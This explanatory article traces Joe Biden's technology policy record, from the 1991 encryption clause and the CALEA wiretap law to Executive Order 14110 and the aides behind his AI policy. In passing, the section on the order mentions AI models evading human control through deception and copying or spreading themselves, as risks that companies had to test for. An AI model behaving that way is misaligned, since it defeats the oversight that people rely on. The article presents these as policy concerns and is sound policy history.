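# Joe Biden's career in technology and AI policy

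## What did Biden do about technology before he became president?

Joseph R. Biden Jr., a Democrat, represented Delaware in the US Senate from 1973 to 2009, served as vice president under Barack Obama from 2009 to 2017, and was president from 2021 to 2025. Generative AI (AI that produces text, images, sound or code on request, such as ChatGPT) became a public issue during his presidency, and on October 30, 2023 he signed Executive Order 14110, the 2023 AI order. By then his record on technology went back more than thirty years, and most of it concerned wiretapping, encryption and copyright.

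A senator introduces bills and votes on them, and a committee chair strongly influences which bills reach the floor. A president can issue an executive order, a written instruction that binds federal agencies without a vote of Congress but that a later president can revoke. Two White House offices matter for Biden's later AI policy. The director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) advises the president on science. The National Security Council coordinates foreign and defence policy, and the national security adviser runs it day to day.

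### The 1991 encryption clause and PGP

In 1991 Biden chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee, which handles crime bills. He introduced the Comprehensive Counter-Terrorism Act, S. 266, on January 24 and a broader crime bill, S. 618, on March 12. The Congressional Record's index lists both under *Biden, Joseph R., Jr. (a Senator from Delaware)*. The two bills shared a sentence about communications firms, as McCullagh (2008) pointed out in *Joe Biden's pro-RIAA, pro-FBI tech voting record*, a critical article for the technology news site CNET.

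The sentence is section 2201 of the U.S. Congress's *Senate Bill 266* (1991). It states "the sense of Congress" that service providers and equipment makers "shall ensure that communications systems permit the government to obtain the plain text" of calls, data and other messages, "when appropriately authorized by law". Plain text is the readable form of a message, which encryption scrambles so that only someone with the right key can read it. A firm that sold its customers strong encryption and kept no key could not have complied.

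A "sense of Congress" clause records an opinion and carries no penalty, even when it uses the word "shall", so nobody would have had to comply. The explanation printed with the bill in the Congressional Record is milder, and describes the section as one that "encourages" manufacturers to design for lawful interception and changes no wiretap law. According to the explanation, the section was needed because terrorists and organised criminals had begun to use cellular phones, which frustrated lawful surveillance, and because without industry's help the police would have to spend tens of millions of dollars on their own interception equipment. McCullagh overstates the clause by describing it as an order to hand over encryption keys. Opponents had a stronger case when they worried about what might follow once Congress had endorsed the principle.

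The clause lasted less than five months. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group for computer users, lobbied the staff of Senator Patrick Leahy, who chaired the Judiciary subcommittee on technology. On June 6 Biden introduced a replacement crime bill, S. 1241, and the next day EFF's newsletter *Senate Anti-Encryption Bill Withdrawn* (1991) reported that the encryption language was gone. The rest of the counterterrorism package failed too. Biden told the Senate in *Judiciary Committee Hearings on Domestic Terrorism* (1993) that the crime bill containing it had not passed because the previous administration opposed it.

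In the same month, June 1991, a Colorado programmer named Phil Zimmermann gave away a program called PGP, short for Pretty Good Privacy. It brought public-key encryption to ordinary e-mail. Each user has two keys, one published and one kept secret. Anyone can use the published key to scramble a message to that user, but only the secret key can unscramble it. This lets strangers write to each other privately without first meeting to exchange a secret. The method relies on arithmetic that is easy to do but very hard to undo, such as multiplying two enormous prime numbers.

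Zimmermann has long said that Biden's bill pushed him to release PGP. In *Declaration of Philip R. Zimmermann*, a court statement for a lawsuit against the State Department, he described the clause as non-binding but said that, had it become real law, it would have forced manufacturers to build in "trap doors". He wanted the public to have encryption "before it became illegal to use it". In *Author's preface to the book*, from the book that printed PGP's source code, Zimmermann (1995) called the work "a race against time".

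Nobody else can really check Zimmermann's account of his own motives, but he has told it consistently, and his details support a narrower claim than the one that usually circulates. He wrote part of the code, a library for handling very large numbers, in late 1986. Brookings' interview-based article *How Joe Biden Accidentally Helped Us All E-Mail in Private* describes a half-finished program that he never had time for until Biden's bill appeared. He then worked on it day and night, missed five mortgage payments and shelved his plans to build a business around it. On this evidence, the bill explains why PGP came out in 1991 and why it was free, but not why it existed at all. McCullagh therefore goes too far in holding Biden's legislation responsible for its creation.

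### The 1994 wiretap law

Three years later Congress did pass a binding law on the design of communications systems, the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act, or CALEA. Courts had been able to authorise wiretaps since 1968, and from 1970 telephone companies had to help carry them out. No court had settled whether a company also had to build its network so that a tap was possible. The question had hardly mattered with fixed lines, where the police could find a point of access with little help, but it became important with cellular networks and features such as call forwarding.

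Accounts of Biden's part in CALEA disagree. McCullagh describes him as a cosponsor who secured the floor vote, and quotes a Wired article that calls the law Biden's "second attempt to introduce such legislation". The documents from 1994 show him mainly as the committee chairman who moved another senator's bill. Leahy introduced it in August, together with Representative Don Edwards in the House, according to a statement EFF (1994) released that day, so Wired was wrong to say that Biden introduced it. Leahy's subcommittee approved the bill on September 23, and the full Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on September 28. Biden submitted the committee's report, *The Digital Telephony Bill of 1994* (Senate Judiciary Committee, 1994), on October 6, and the Senate passed the bill, *S. 2375* (U.S. Congress, 1994), the next day. McCullagh is right that the bill moved quickly. It took less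 than two months, and a chairman who disliked it could have slowed it down.

Under CALEA, a telephone carrier must be able to isolate a target's calls, identify whom the target is calling, and pass both to the police at another location without the target noticing. A court can fine a carrier up to $10,000 a day for failing to comply. The Senate Judiciary Committee also spelled out the bill's limits. The police could not dictate a particular design or forbid a new service, and the requirements did not cover e-mail or other online services. A carrier did not have to decrypt a customer's messages unless it had supplied the encryption and held the key. On encryption, the 1994 law therefore required less than the clause Biden proposed in 1991, although that clause, unlike the law, was not binding.

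The main dispute was whether anyone needed the law. When the first Bush administration proposed a much broader version in 1992, a coalition of technology companies and civil liberties groups replied that there had been few problems with wiretaps, and none caused by the design of equipment. Leahy (1992), in *Administration's Digital Telephony Proposal*, put their analysis in the Congressional Record. Courts across the country had authorised only 856 wiretaps on the content of communications in 1991, and the coalition thought it odd to redesign every network for so few. By March 1994 the FBI's director, Louis Freeh, could cite an informal FBI survey that counted 91 incidents in which technology had blocked lawful surveillance, a third of them on cellular systems. The survey was not strong evidence, since the FBI wanted the law, but the General Accounting Office, which audits the government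 for Congress, had also found real technical obstacles. The committee relied on both.

Privacy advocates split over the result. EFF still opposed the idea of building networks for wiretapping, but its policy director, Jerry Berman, credited Leahy, Edwards "and Senator Biden" with significant privacy gains. The main one was that police now had to persuade a court before obtaining records of whom someone e-mails or what they look at online. Until then, a subpoena had been enough. McCullagh writes that the compromise caused turmoil inside EFF, and that Berman and a colleague left to found a rival group, the Center for Democracy and Technology. He adds that the FBI later managed to extend CALEA to internet service providers, which EFF had been glad to see left out. He also quotes a secret White House memo from the first Bush administration that called a win on wiretapping "a beachhead" for a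 later move against encryption. The memo was not Biden's, but it shows that people who feared a next step had reason to.

### Terrorism and online speech

Biden repeatedly addressed surveillance through bills on terrorism. In February 1995 he introduced the Omnibus Counterterrorism Act, which would have expanded wiretap powers and allowed secret evidence in prosecutions. When Congress debated the Patriot Act after the attacks of September 11, 2001, he claimed part of the credit. The Intercept's *2001*, a critical profile, quotes him telling the Senate that several of its provisions were "identical or nearly identical" to ones he had proposed, and that the law would not upset the balance with civil liberties.

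One of Biden's arguments for it, that the FBI could get a wiretap to investigate the mafia but not terrorists, was wrong. The Center for Democracy and Technology replied that criminal investigators had long been able to use wiretaps against terrorists, and McCullagh adds that Biden should have known this after a decade of sponsoring wiretap bills.

He also tried to restrict what people could publish online. In 1996 he proposed making it a felony, with up to 20 years in prison, to post bomb-making instructions on the internet, and warned senators about recipes for "baby-food bombs". Congress ordered a study of whether the constitutional right to free speech protected such material. The study concluded that a slightly modified version of the proposal would probably survive in court, and Biden and Senator Dianne Feinstein reintroduced it and got it passed into law. Four years later, by McCullagh's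 count, the law had led to one conviction, that of a 20-year-old who ran an anarchist website.

His position on surveillance had shifted by 2007, when he was running for president. He attacked the second Bush administration for listening to Americans' conversations without a judge's approval, and he later voted against a surveillance bill that shielded telephone companies from lawsuits for helping, though Obama voted for it. McCullagh attributes the change largely to party politics and the coming primaries, and the timing fits. But Biden's own wiretap bills of the 1990s had not proposed wiretapping without a court's approval. Both the 1991 clause and CALEA assumed lawful authority first.

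### Copyright, file-sharing and net neutrality

Biden sided with the record companies and film studios on copyright. In February 2002, as chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, he held a hearing called "Theft of American Intellectual Property". Its witnesses came from the Justice Department, Microsoft and the two main trade groups, the Recording Industry Association of America and the Motion Picture Association of America. He invited no one from internet companies, consumer groups or the peer-to-peer networks, on which users copy files directly from one another's computers. Sharman Networks, which distributed the file-sharing program Kazaa, wrote to him afterwards to complain of "one-sided and unsubstantiated attacks".

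That year he also sponsored a bill to make it a federal felony to trick certain devices into playing unauthorised music or running unapproved programs. News Corp. and other media companies supported it, but Verizon, Microsoft, Apple, eBay and Yahoo lobbied against it, and it did not pass. A few months later he signed a letter urging the Justice Department to prosecute people who deliberately let others copy files in bulk from their computers. McCullagh notes that critics thought the film and music industries should pay for their own lawsuits. In 2007 Biden backed another RIAA-supported bill, the Perform Act, which would have limited recording of individual songs from satellite and internet radio.

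Unlike these copyright bills, Biden's plan to fund the policing of file-sharing networks was mostly for investigating child pornography, as McCullagh makes clear. In April 2008, after a Wyoming police officer demonstrated a tracking program at a Senate hearing, Biden proposed spending $1 billion so that police could monitor peer-to-peer networks for illegal activity. In May the Judiciary Committee approved a Biden bill that included a little over that sum. Kramer (2008), in *Dem VP Pick Biden's Tech Policy*, lists the plan under his ties to the music and film lobbies. McCullagh objected that part of the bill duplicated powers prosecutors already had. The full Senate had not voted on it when McCullagh wrote in August 2008.

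Net neutrality is the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike, without blocking or slowing some sites to favour others. In 2006, Biden doubted that Congress needed to legislate for it before a problem arose. He told a hearing that if a provider did abuse its position, the outcry would be so great that the chairman would need the largest room in the Capitol for the next meeting, with lines stretching to the White House. Obama wanted the Federal Communications Commission to have authority to act before any abuse occurred. Kramer thought it was too soon to say whether Biden would adopt Obama's position as his running mate.

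### Two scorecards

When Obama chose Biden as his running mate in August 2008, McCullagh reported that he ranked near the bottom of CNET's guide for technology voters, with 37.5 percent. The figure was two years old. It came from the 2006 edition of the guide, which graded Senate votes from July 1998 to May 2005, and CNET marked him down for supporting internet filters in schools and libraries and, at times, taxes on the internet. (For the 2008 edition CNET sent him ten questions, which he declined to answer.)

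The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which also grades members of Congress, rated Biden more favorably. According to The Intercept, which calls the rating lukewarm, the ACLU gave him 60 percent for 2001 and 2002, a period that includes his vote for the Patriot Act. McCullagh concedes in an otherwise hostile article that Biden does well on the ACLU's scorecard.

Both figures can be right because the two groups measured different things. A vote to tax internet sales lowers a senator's CNET score but has nothing to do with civil liberties, while the ACLU grades votes on all individual rights, most of which don't involve technology. Neither figure captures much of what made Biden's reputation among privacy advocates. The encryption clause and CALEA came before the first vote CNET counted. The clause was dropped without a separate floor vote, and the 2002 copyright bill failed under lobbying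 pressure. Scores based on floor votes also leave out drafting bills, choosing witnesses and running a committee, which is how Biden did most of his work on technology.

### The vice presidency

When Biden became vice president in January 2009, he could no longer introduce bills, and he could vote in the Senate only to break a tie. Two of his vice-presidential aides, Bruce Reed and Jake Sullivan, later helped run his AI policy.

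The argument over encryption resumed while Biden was vice president. In 2014 Apple and Google announced that they would encrypt the whole contents of phones so that even the companies could not unlock them. That October the FBI's director, James Comey, asked for "a regulatory or legislative fix", much as a predecessor had in the 1990s. *The Feds Want a Back Door Into Your Computer. Again* (McCullagh, 2015) traced the demand back to the 1991 bill. McCullagh noted that by then people were checking their e-mail and banking online with fairly secure encryption, and no law required a back door in it.

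## How did AI reach President Biden's agenda, and what did he do about it?

In Biden's first two years as president, his technology policy focused mainly on the power of the largest internet companies. In June 2021 he made Lina Khan, a legal scholar known for her critique of Amazon, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law. A month later he signed an executive order calling for closer scrutiny of mergers by dominant internet platforms. He also wanted Congress to change Section 230, the 1996 provision that shields websites from liability for what their users post.

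On September 8, 2022, Biden gathered critics of the technology industry and put forward six proposals for Congress, which Carpenter (2022) reviewed for Fortune in *Why Joe Biden's last-minute tech reform push is too little, too late*. They covered competition, privacy, protection for children, Section 230, openness about platforms' algorithms, and an end to discriminatory algorithms. Only the last two touched on AI. Carpenter thought only one of the bills behind the proposals had a realistic chance. That competition bill would have stopped large technology firms from favouring their own products, but it seemed to lack the 60 votes it needed in the Senate. A privacy bill had passed a House committee easily, but Speaker Nancy Pelosi objected that it would override stronger state laws, including California's. Congress passed neither bill.

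In the autumn of 2022, the administration published its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and restricted exports of advanced chips to China. But AI became a regular subject of Biden's speeches only after OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. In his remarks on AI through 2023, he repeatedly asked Congress, as he had before ChatGPT, to limit the personal data companies collect and ban advertising targeted at children.

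### From the science advisers to the voluntary commitments

On April 4, 2023, Biden met his council of science advisers to discuss AI. VentureBeat's *Biden says U.S. must address potential risks of AI* noted that about a week earlier, Elon Musk and others had signed an open letter proposing a six-month pause on large-scale AI development. Biden did not take up the idea. In his *Remarks in a Meeting With the President's Council of Advisers* (2023), he argued, as he did for the rest of the year, that social media had shown the harm a powerful technology could do without safeguards, especially to young people, so companies should make sure their AI products were safe before releasing them. When a reporter asked whether AI was dangerous, he said, "It remains to be seen. It could be."

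A month later, on May 4, Vice President Kamala Harris met four chief executives, whom Tom's Hardware lists as OpenAI's Sam Altman, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Sundar Pichai of Google and its parent company, Alphabet. Biden dropped by, according to the White House (2023), to remind the companies of their responsibility for safety. SecurityWeek's *Biden, Harris Meet With CEOs About AI Risks* quotes him telling the executives that their work had "enormous potential and enormous danger", and that he hoped they could "educate us" on how to protect society. Fortune (2023) reported that by June, senior officials were meeting two or three times a week on AI, and the office of Biden's chief of staff, Jeff Zients, was preparing federal action.

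On June 20, Biden met AI experts in San Francisco. According to the White House transcript, he told the group "I have a lot to learn" and listed privacy, bias and disinformation among the risks of AI.

The first concrete result came on July 21, when seven companies agreed to the voluntary commitments, a set of safety promises with no legal penalty for breaking them. Bloomberg Government's *Biden Vows to Stay 'Vigilant' on AI as Firms Unveil Safeguards* (2023) names the seven as Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection AI. Biden (2023), in *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence*, described the promises:

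- to test systems before release, assess their risks and make the results public;
- to protect models against cyber threats and share good security practice;
- to label AI-generated or altered content, root out bias, strengthen privacy and shield children from harm;
- to find ways for AI to help with problems such as cancer and climate change.

Biden called the commitments "real" and "concrete", and by late September fifteen companies had joined. But the commitments were not enforceable like regulations. AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, classifies them as enacted by private companies, not the government. In the same speech, Biden also called them a "promising step" and said that managing the risk would take new laws, regulations and oversight.

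He was also hearing conflicting advice. At another meeting with his science advisers on September 27, he said the leading AI developers he had met showed "vast differences" over both the technology's potential and its dangers (*Remarks Prior to a Meeting With the President's Council of Advisers*, 2023). He still promised executive action that fall.

### What his staff said about his interest

Most of what is public about Biden's private interest in AI comes from his own staff. Zients told the Associated Press that Biden had wanted the government to move at least as fast as the technology (Boak and O'Brien, 2023, *Biden signing new AI order*). Bruce Reed, by then deputy chief of staff, told the AP that the president was "as impressed and alarmed as anyone". Reed said Biden had seen fake AI images of himself and his dog, read bad AI poetry, and heard voice cloning, which can turn three seconds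 of someone's speech into an entire fake conversation. On Thursday, October 26, Biden reviewed the final order with aides in the Oval Office. The meeting was scheduled for 30 minutes but lasted 70, in a week that also included a mass shooting in Maine, the war between Israel and Hamas, and the election of a new House speaker.

People tend to remember that Biden watched *Mission: Impossible — Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David one weekend, but AI was already on his agenda by then. The film, in which a rogue AI sinks a submarine and kills its crew, opened in July 2023, three months after the April meeting. Reed, who watched it with him, said that if Biden had not been worried before, "he saw plenty more to worry about".

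Aides have an incentive to portray a president as curious and engaged on the day he signs an order, and nobody outside the room can confirm how long the review lasted or why. But Biden's public remarks support some of their account. He had been saying since April that social media showed the harm of acting without safeguards, which fits the AP's report that he thought government had been late to deal with social media. At the signing, he joked about wondering "When the hell did I say that?" while watching a fake video of himself.

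### How the 2023 AI order worked

Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (White House, 2023) on October 30, 2023. Its main demands on AI companies are in section 4.2, which relies on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct or question private industry for national defence.

The order defined "dual-use foundation models" as large, general-purpose models that perform well, or could easily be modified to do so, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if it had safeguards to stop users from exploiting these abilities.

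A company that was developing such a model, or intended to, had to tell the government its training plans and how it protected the training process from sophisticated threats. It also had to report who held the model weights (the numbers inside a model that determine its outputs), how it guarded them, and the results of its red-team tests, in which testers try to make the system fail or misbehave. Anyone who owned a very large computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power.

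It is hard to tell from a definition like this which models count, so the order set a temporary threshold for the Commerce Department to revise. A model counted if training it took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23.

OpenAI has not published a figure for GPT-4, its leading model when Biden signed the order, but the research group Epoch AI estimates its training compute at about 2 × 10^25 operations. Dividing the threshold by that number gives

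10^26 ÷ (2 × 10^25) = 5.

A model needed about five times GPT-4's training compute to cross the threshold of 10^26 operations. The cluster rule covered clusters with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. At full speed, such a cluster would need 10^6 seconds, or just under 12 days, to reach 10^26 operations, and in practice it would need considerably longer because chips never sustain their theoretical maximum. The threshold was aimed at the next generation of models, and companies had to report planned training as well as finished work, so the government would learn about those models before they were built.

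The rest of the order mostly consisted of instructions to agencies, with deadlines that ran from 90 to 365 days. The main ones on safety were these:

| Deadline | Who | Task |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | Commerce | Require the reports from AI developers and cluster owners |
| 180 days | Homeland Security | Evaluate how AI could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons |
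| 180 days | OSTP | Set up a framework for screening orders of synthetic DNA and similar molecules |
| 240 days | Commerce | Report on ways to label, detect and trace AI-generated content |
| 270 days | Commerce, through its standards institute, NIST | Write guidelines for safe development and red-team testing |
| 270 days | Energy | Plan tools for testing whether models create nuclear, biological or chemical threats |

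Commerce also had to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models on their computers. *What's in Biden's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence?* (Dougall and Ostrowski, 2024) lists many other measures, including faster visas for AI specialists, a study of AI's effect on jobs, and a national security memorandum. Biden signed the memorandum in October 2024.

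On November 1, 2023, two days after Biden signed the order, Harris announced in London that the Commerce Department would create an AI Safety Institute within NIST to take on the testing work. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the institute test new models before release. This was voluntary, since the order required developers to report their own test results but not to submit models to the government for testing.

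When he signed the order, Biden described it as stricter than it was. In *Remarks on Signing an Executive Order*, Biden (2023) said that companies would have to "prove" their most powerful systems were safe "before allowing them to be used", and would share "rigorous independent test results". Section 4.2 required only reports. It did not require outside testers or give any official the power to block a release. Biden also made the labelling rules sound stronger than they were, saying that the new standards would let people tell whether content was real. The order called for a report on labelling methods and then, as Dougall and Ostrowski explain, guidance for federal agencies on the content they published, so a private company could still release unlabelled AI video.

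### Too much or too little?

Many Republicans thought Biden had stretched the Defense Production Act too far. In March 2024 a House oversight subcommittee held a hearing called "White House Overreach on AI". Critics argued that Congress had written the act so that the government could get the goods it needed in an emergency, and that a president who wanted to supervise commercial software should ask Congress for that power.

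The administration's answer is partly in the order's wording, which ties the reports to "the continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI", including for national defence and critical infrastructure. At the signing, Biden also noted that the government had used the same law to develop COVID vaccines, so its use had not been confined to war. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a permanent reporting rule and argued that it needed the information to know whether the defence industry could depend on these models. The law lets the government question companies, so a demand for information was easier to defend legally than the licensing power Biden seemed to describe in his speech would have been. Still, the link to defence was weak for a model that a company built to sell to the public. No court settled the matter before Biden's successor revoked the order.

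Other critics, mostly on the left, thought the order was too weak. Boak and O'Brien (2023), in *Biden signs executive order creating rules for artificial intelligence development*, compared it with the European Union's forthcoming AI law, which was set to ban real-time facial recognition in public. Biden's order appeared to ask agencies only to review how they used AI in criminal justice. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former official who had helped draft the administration's AI principles, said law enforcement's use of facial recognition and drones, including at the border, was one of the hardest problems inside the government.

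Biden largely conceded that the order was not enough. He called it "bold action" but said "we still need Congress to act", and he planned to meet Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer and a bipartisan group of senators the next day. Alexandra Reeve Givens, who runs the Center for Democracy and Technology, defended the order, telling the AP that the administration was using "the levers it can control" while Congress debated. That seems a fair description, since an executive order could not create new penalties for AI companies and Congress passed no comprehensive AI law while Biden was in office.

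### The New Hampshire robocall and the 2024 speeches

In January 2024, less than three months after Biden had warned about cloned voices, thousands of New Hampshire voters received a phone call that used a clone of his voice. The call came just before the state's presidential primary and told them to skip it and save their vote for November. It included one of Biden's catchphrases, "What a bunch of malarkey", as New Hampshire Public Radio (2024) reported.

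Steve Kramer, a political operative from New Orleans, admitted to creating the calls, and a street magician told NBC News that Kramer had hired him to make the recording. Kramer had worked for Dean Phillips, who was challenging Biden for the Democratic nomination, but the Phillips campaign denied any part in it. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telephone service, fined Kramer $6 million, and the company that delivered the calls agreed to pay $1 million. The 2023 AI order had no penalty for faking a person's voice. New Hampshire Public Radio's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025) reports that a jury acquitted Kramer in June 2025 of 11 counts of voter suppression and 11 of impersonating a candidate, after he testified that he had meant the calls as a warning about AI.

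In his State of the Union address on March 7, 2024, Biden told Congress to harness AI's promise, protect people from its peril, and "Ban AI voice impersonations and more", according to the American Presidency Project's transcript. He then moved on to veterans. Nextgov's *Biden calls for ban of AI voice impersonations* (2024) connected the line with the robocall. Biden did not say whether the ban would cover parody, film dubbing or synthetic voices for people who have lost their own, and Congress did not pass one during his term.

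Biden gave AI more time in his last speech to the UN General Assembly, on September 24, 2024 (Biden, 2024, *Remarks to the United Nations General Assembly in New York City*). He took credit for the Assembly's first resolution on AI but called the work so far "just the tip of the iceberg". He said nobody knew how AI would develop, and that there might be "no greater test of our leadership" than how governments dealt with it.

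### Which dangers did he talk about?

Biden was most specific about fraud and deception. He repeatedly brought up fake images, disinformation and cloned voices, and gave the example of a scammer who imitates a relative in trouble. He also spoke often about privacy, algorithms that discriminate in housing, benefits or hiring, and social media that uses teenagers' data to keep them hooked.

Biden mentioned jobs regularly but in less detail. In July 2023 he said that AI could disrupt jobs and industries, and the executive order he signed that October commissioned a study of the problem. He talked more about weapons over time. In April 2023 he referred only to risks to "national security", but by October he was talking about hackers and about chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and in 2024 he warned the UN of "novel pathogens" and "bioweapons". He also warned the UN that dictators could use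 AI to control their own people.

In his main speeches on AI in 2023 and 2024, Biden never warned in his own voice that people might lose control of it. He came closest on June 1, 2023, when he told graduating cadets about a meeting with eight leading AI scientists. He said in *Commencement Address at the United States Air Force Academy* (2023) that some of them were "very worried" that AI could "overtake human thinking and planning", but he did not say whether he agreed. That September, in *Remarks to the United Nations General Assembly in New York City* (2023), he told world leaders that they must govern AI and "not the other way around, having it govern us". He was arguing for regulation and did not describe how AI might come to govern people.

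The order Biden signed was more explicit about AI escaping human control than his speeches were. It listed evasion of human control among the dangers that defined a covered model. It also required companies to report any tests they had run on whether a model could copy or spread itself, even before NIST had written its testing guidelines.

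## Which aides shaped his AI policy, and what did each contribute?

Biden and his chief of staff, Jeff Zients, assigned Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff, to develop an AI strategy. Reed chaired the regular White House meetings on AI, which Arati Prabhakar, the director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, usually attended. Ben Buchanan, a scholar of cyber conflict, worked on AI first from the national security side and later with Zients's office. Reed came to AI from work on social media and children, while Buchanan and Sullivan came to it from work on China.

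### Bruce Reed

Reed had spent most of his career in the wing of the Democratic Party friendliest to Silicon Valley. He wrote speeches for Senator Al Gore, became policy director of the centrist Democratic Leadership Council, and worked in Bill Clinton's White House on welfare reform and the 1994 crime bill. *The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order*, a Politico Magazine profile for which Reed gave two interviews, traces his change of mind about the industry partly to his family. He let his children play Neopets but not use Facebook. In 2011 he became Vice President Biden's chief of staff, and on trips to Silicon Valley with Biden he found that its leaders dismissed worries about their effect on the world.

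From 2015 to 2020 Reed advised Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates films, games and apps for children and lobbies on their behalf. In 2018 he helped negotiate California's consumer privacy law. A property developer was funding a ballot initiative on privacy, and legislators needed a bill that would satisfy him without provoking the technology companies into killing it. Reed guessed that Apple might negotiate, which provided an opening. Privacy advocates thought the law was weak, and the industry thought it was unworkable. Two years later Reed and the group's founder, Jim Steyer, published a plan to repeal and replace Section 230, the liability shield for websites. Mike Masnick, editor of the technology blog TechDirt, called the proposal "as destructive as it is ignorant".

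AI was not a priority at first. Tim Wu, who joined the White House in 2021 to work on competition, remembers Reed writing him a list of technology problems on a card, with AI at the bottom. It became a higher priority in the spring of 2023, when Reed invited Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google, and colleagues from the Center for Humane Technology. They argued that social media companies had already used AI to manipulate people's attention. According to someone in the room, Harris told Reed that society had lost its first battle with AI. The group also said that the new generative tools would soon find holes in computer code in an instant and copy a voice from three seconds of speech.

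Reed says the meeting hardened his view. He had helped set up Harris's organisation in 2018, so the briefing was hardly neutral, and it probably confirmed what he already thought about technology companies. But its influence is clear in his later remarks. He mentioned the three seconds of speech again when describing what had alarmed Biden, and said voice cloning was the danger that kept him up at night. He told Politico that the White House worried about homemade bioweapons but was "just as worried about what scammers can do".

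After Biden signed the 2023 AI order, Reed's main task was to make the agencies carry it out. He convened the White House AI Council, a group of senior officials from across the government. On January 29, 2024, the White House announced that agencies had finished every task with a 90-day deadline. Nine agencies had assessed how AI could endanger the infrastructure they oversaw. These claims were based on the agencies' own progress reports.

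Reed returned to Common Sense Media in March 2025 to run its AI work. In the organisation's *White House AI Chief Bruce Reed to Head Common Sense AI* (2025), he said AI must help, not hurt, the young people whose future it will shape. KQED's *Keep Teens Off ChatGPT, Says Youth AI Safety Institute* reported that in October 2026 the organisation's Youth AI Safety Institute rated OpenAI's version of ChatGPT for teenagers an "Unacceptable Risk", a finding OpenAI disputes.

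### Arati Prabhakar and the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights

Prabhakar, an applied physicist, had run NIST, the government's standards institute, and DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for speculative research. She took over OSTP in October 2022, just as it published the administration's first major statement on AI, the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. Most of the credit for the Blueprint belongs to her predecessor, the sociologist Alondra Nelson, whose staff drafted it under Reed's guidance.

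The Blueprint set out five principles. Automated systems should be safe and effective, they should not discriminate, and they should protect people's data. People should know when a system is making a decision about them and why, and they should be able to reach a human instead. Many of its 73 pages cover ordinary decisions, such as who gets credit. The Blueprint had no legal force. It also gave the police more leeway than other users of AI, on the grounds that principles such as transparency might need to be applied differently in law enforcement. Civil rights advocates objected because police use of facial recognition was among their main concerns.

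Prabhakar's best-known contribution was to show Biden what AI could do. Levy (2024) writes in *The Behind the Scenes Techno-Wizardry of Arati Prabhakar* that she carried a laptop into the Oval Office in March 2023. Another 2024 profile, *Arati Prabhakar*, dates what may be the same session to about a month later. They asked ChatGPT about a fairly obscure legal case that Biden knew, then had it explain the case to a first grader, write a legal brief and write a song. Prabhakar recalled that Biden immediately asked how people would use it.

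The 2023 AI order would probably have happened without Prabhakar, though Levy's profile suggests it might not have. Reed was getting his own warnings that spring, and Levy attributes the burst of activity to the shock of ChatGPT. Prabhakar did help keep AI on Biden's agenda, and he discussed it with his science advisers twice that year. She left office with Biden in January 2025.

### Ben Buchanan

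Buchanan had written books on hacking and international politics and taught at Georgetown University before he joined the White House in 2021. In the summer of 2020, he argued in Foreign Affairs that the United States was wrong to treat data as the key to competition in AI and should focus on computing power. He based this on the "scaling laws" published that year by Dario Amodei and other researchers, some of whom later founded Anthropic. They found that AI models improved predictably as developers trained them with more computation. If that held, a country that could not get enough advanced chips would fall behind.

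In *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, a ChinaTalk interview recorded in late 2025, Buchanan concedes that he could not have proved this in 2021. He was one of a small group in the White House who believed it, along with Tarun Chhabra, Saif Khan, Chris McGuire and Teddy Collins. Most officials at the time were thinking about COVID, Afghanistan and Ukraine, and one colleague told Buchanan that he had worked out the theory but the meeting was about practice. The group spent two years getting the chip controls through the government.

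He later became the White House special adviser on AI and worked more on domestic policy. He estimated that the government hired more than a thousand people in 2023 and 2024 to build its expertise. He also pushed for the AI Cyber Challenge, a DARPA contest to see whether AI could find and fix software flaws. In the interview, he pointed to a Google system that had found serious flaws nobody knew about.

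In March 2025 the New York Times columnist Ezra Klein interviewed Buchanan for *The Government Knows AGI is Coming* (2025). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means an AI system that can beat humans at almost any cognitive task. Buchanan said the administration had been laying a foundation for AGI, which would arrive after it left office. Klein was frustrated that people who expected so large a change within two or three years had so little to say about what to do. His complaint is reasonable for domestic policy, which produced a study of AI's effect on jobs but no plan for large job losses. But Buchanan's group did act on chips before most of Washington was paying attention.

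Buchanan now teaches at Johns Hopkins University and advises Anthropic and other companies, work he disclosed to ChinaTalk. In August 2026 the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, began publishing a list of ties between former Biden officials and the AI industry (Beaty, 2026, *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials*).

### Jake Sullivan and the contest with China

Sullivan, a lawyer, had been a senior aide to Hillary Clinton at the State Department and then Vice President Biden's national security adviser. He took the same job under President Biden. He said in ChinaTalk's *Jake Sullivan* that, unusually for someone in the post, he wanted to be involved in domestic industrial policy, and that he created a technology directorate within the National Security Council.

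The first big result was the CHIPS and Science Act, which Biden signed in August 2022. It provided about $52 billion for the semiconductor industry, most of it to subsidise factories in the United States. Buchanan, who takes no credit for it, says it was a supply-chain policy and had nothing to do with AGI. American firms designed the best chips but relied on factories in Asia to make them, especially in Taiwan. Sullivan argues at length in *The Tech High Ground* (Sullivan, 2026) that a country that stops manufacturing eventually loses the engineering knowledge it needs to invent.

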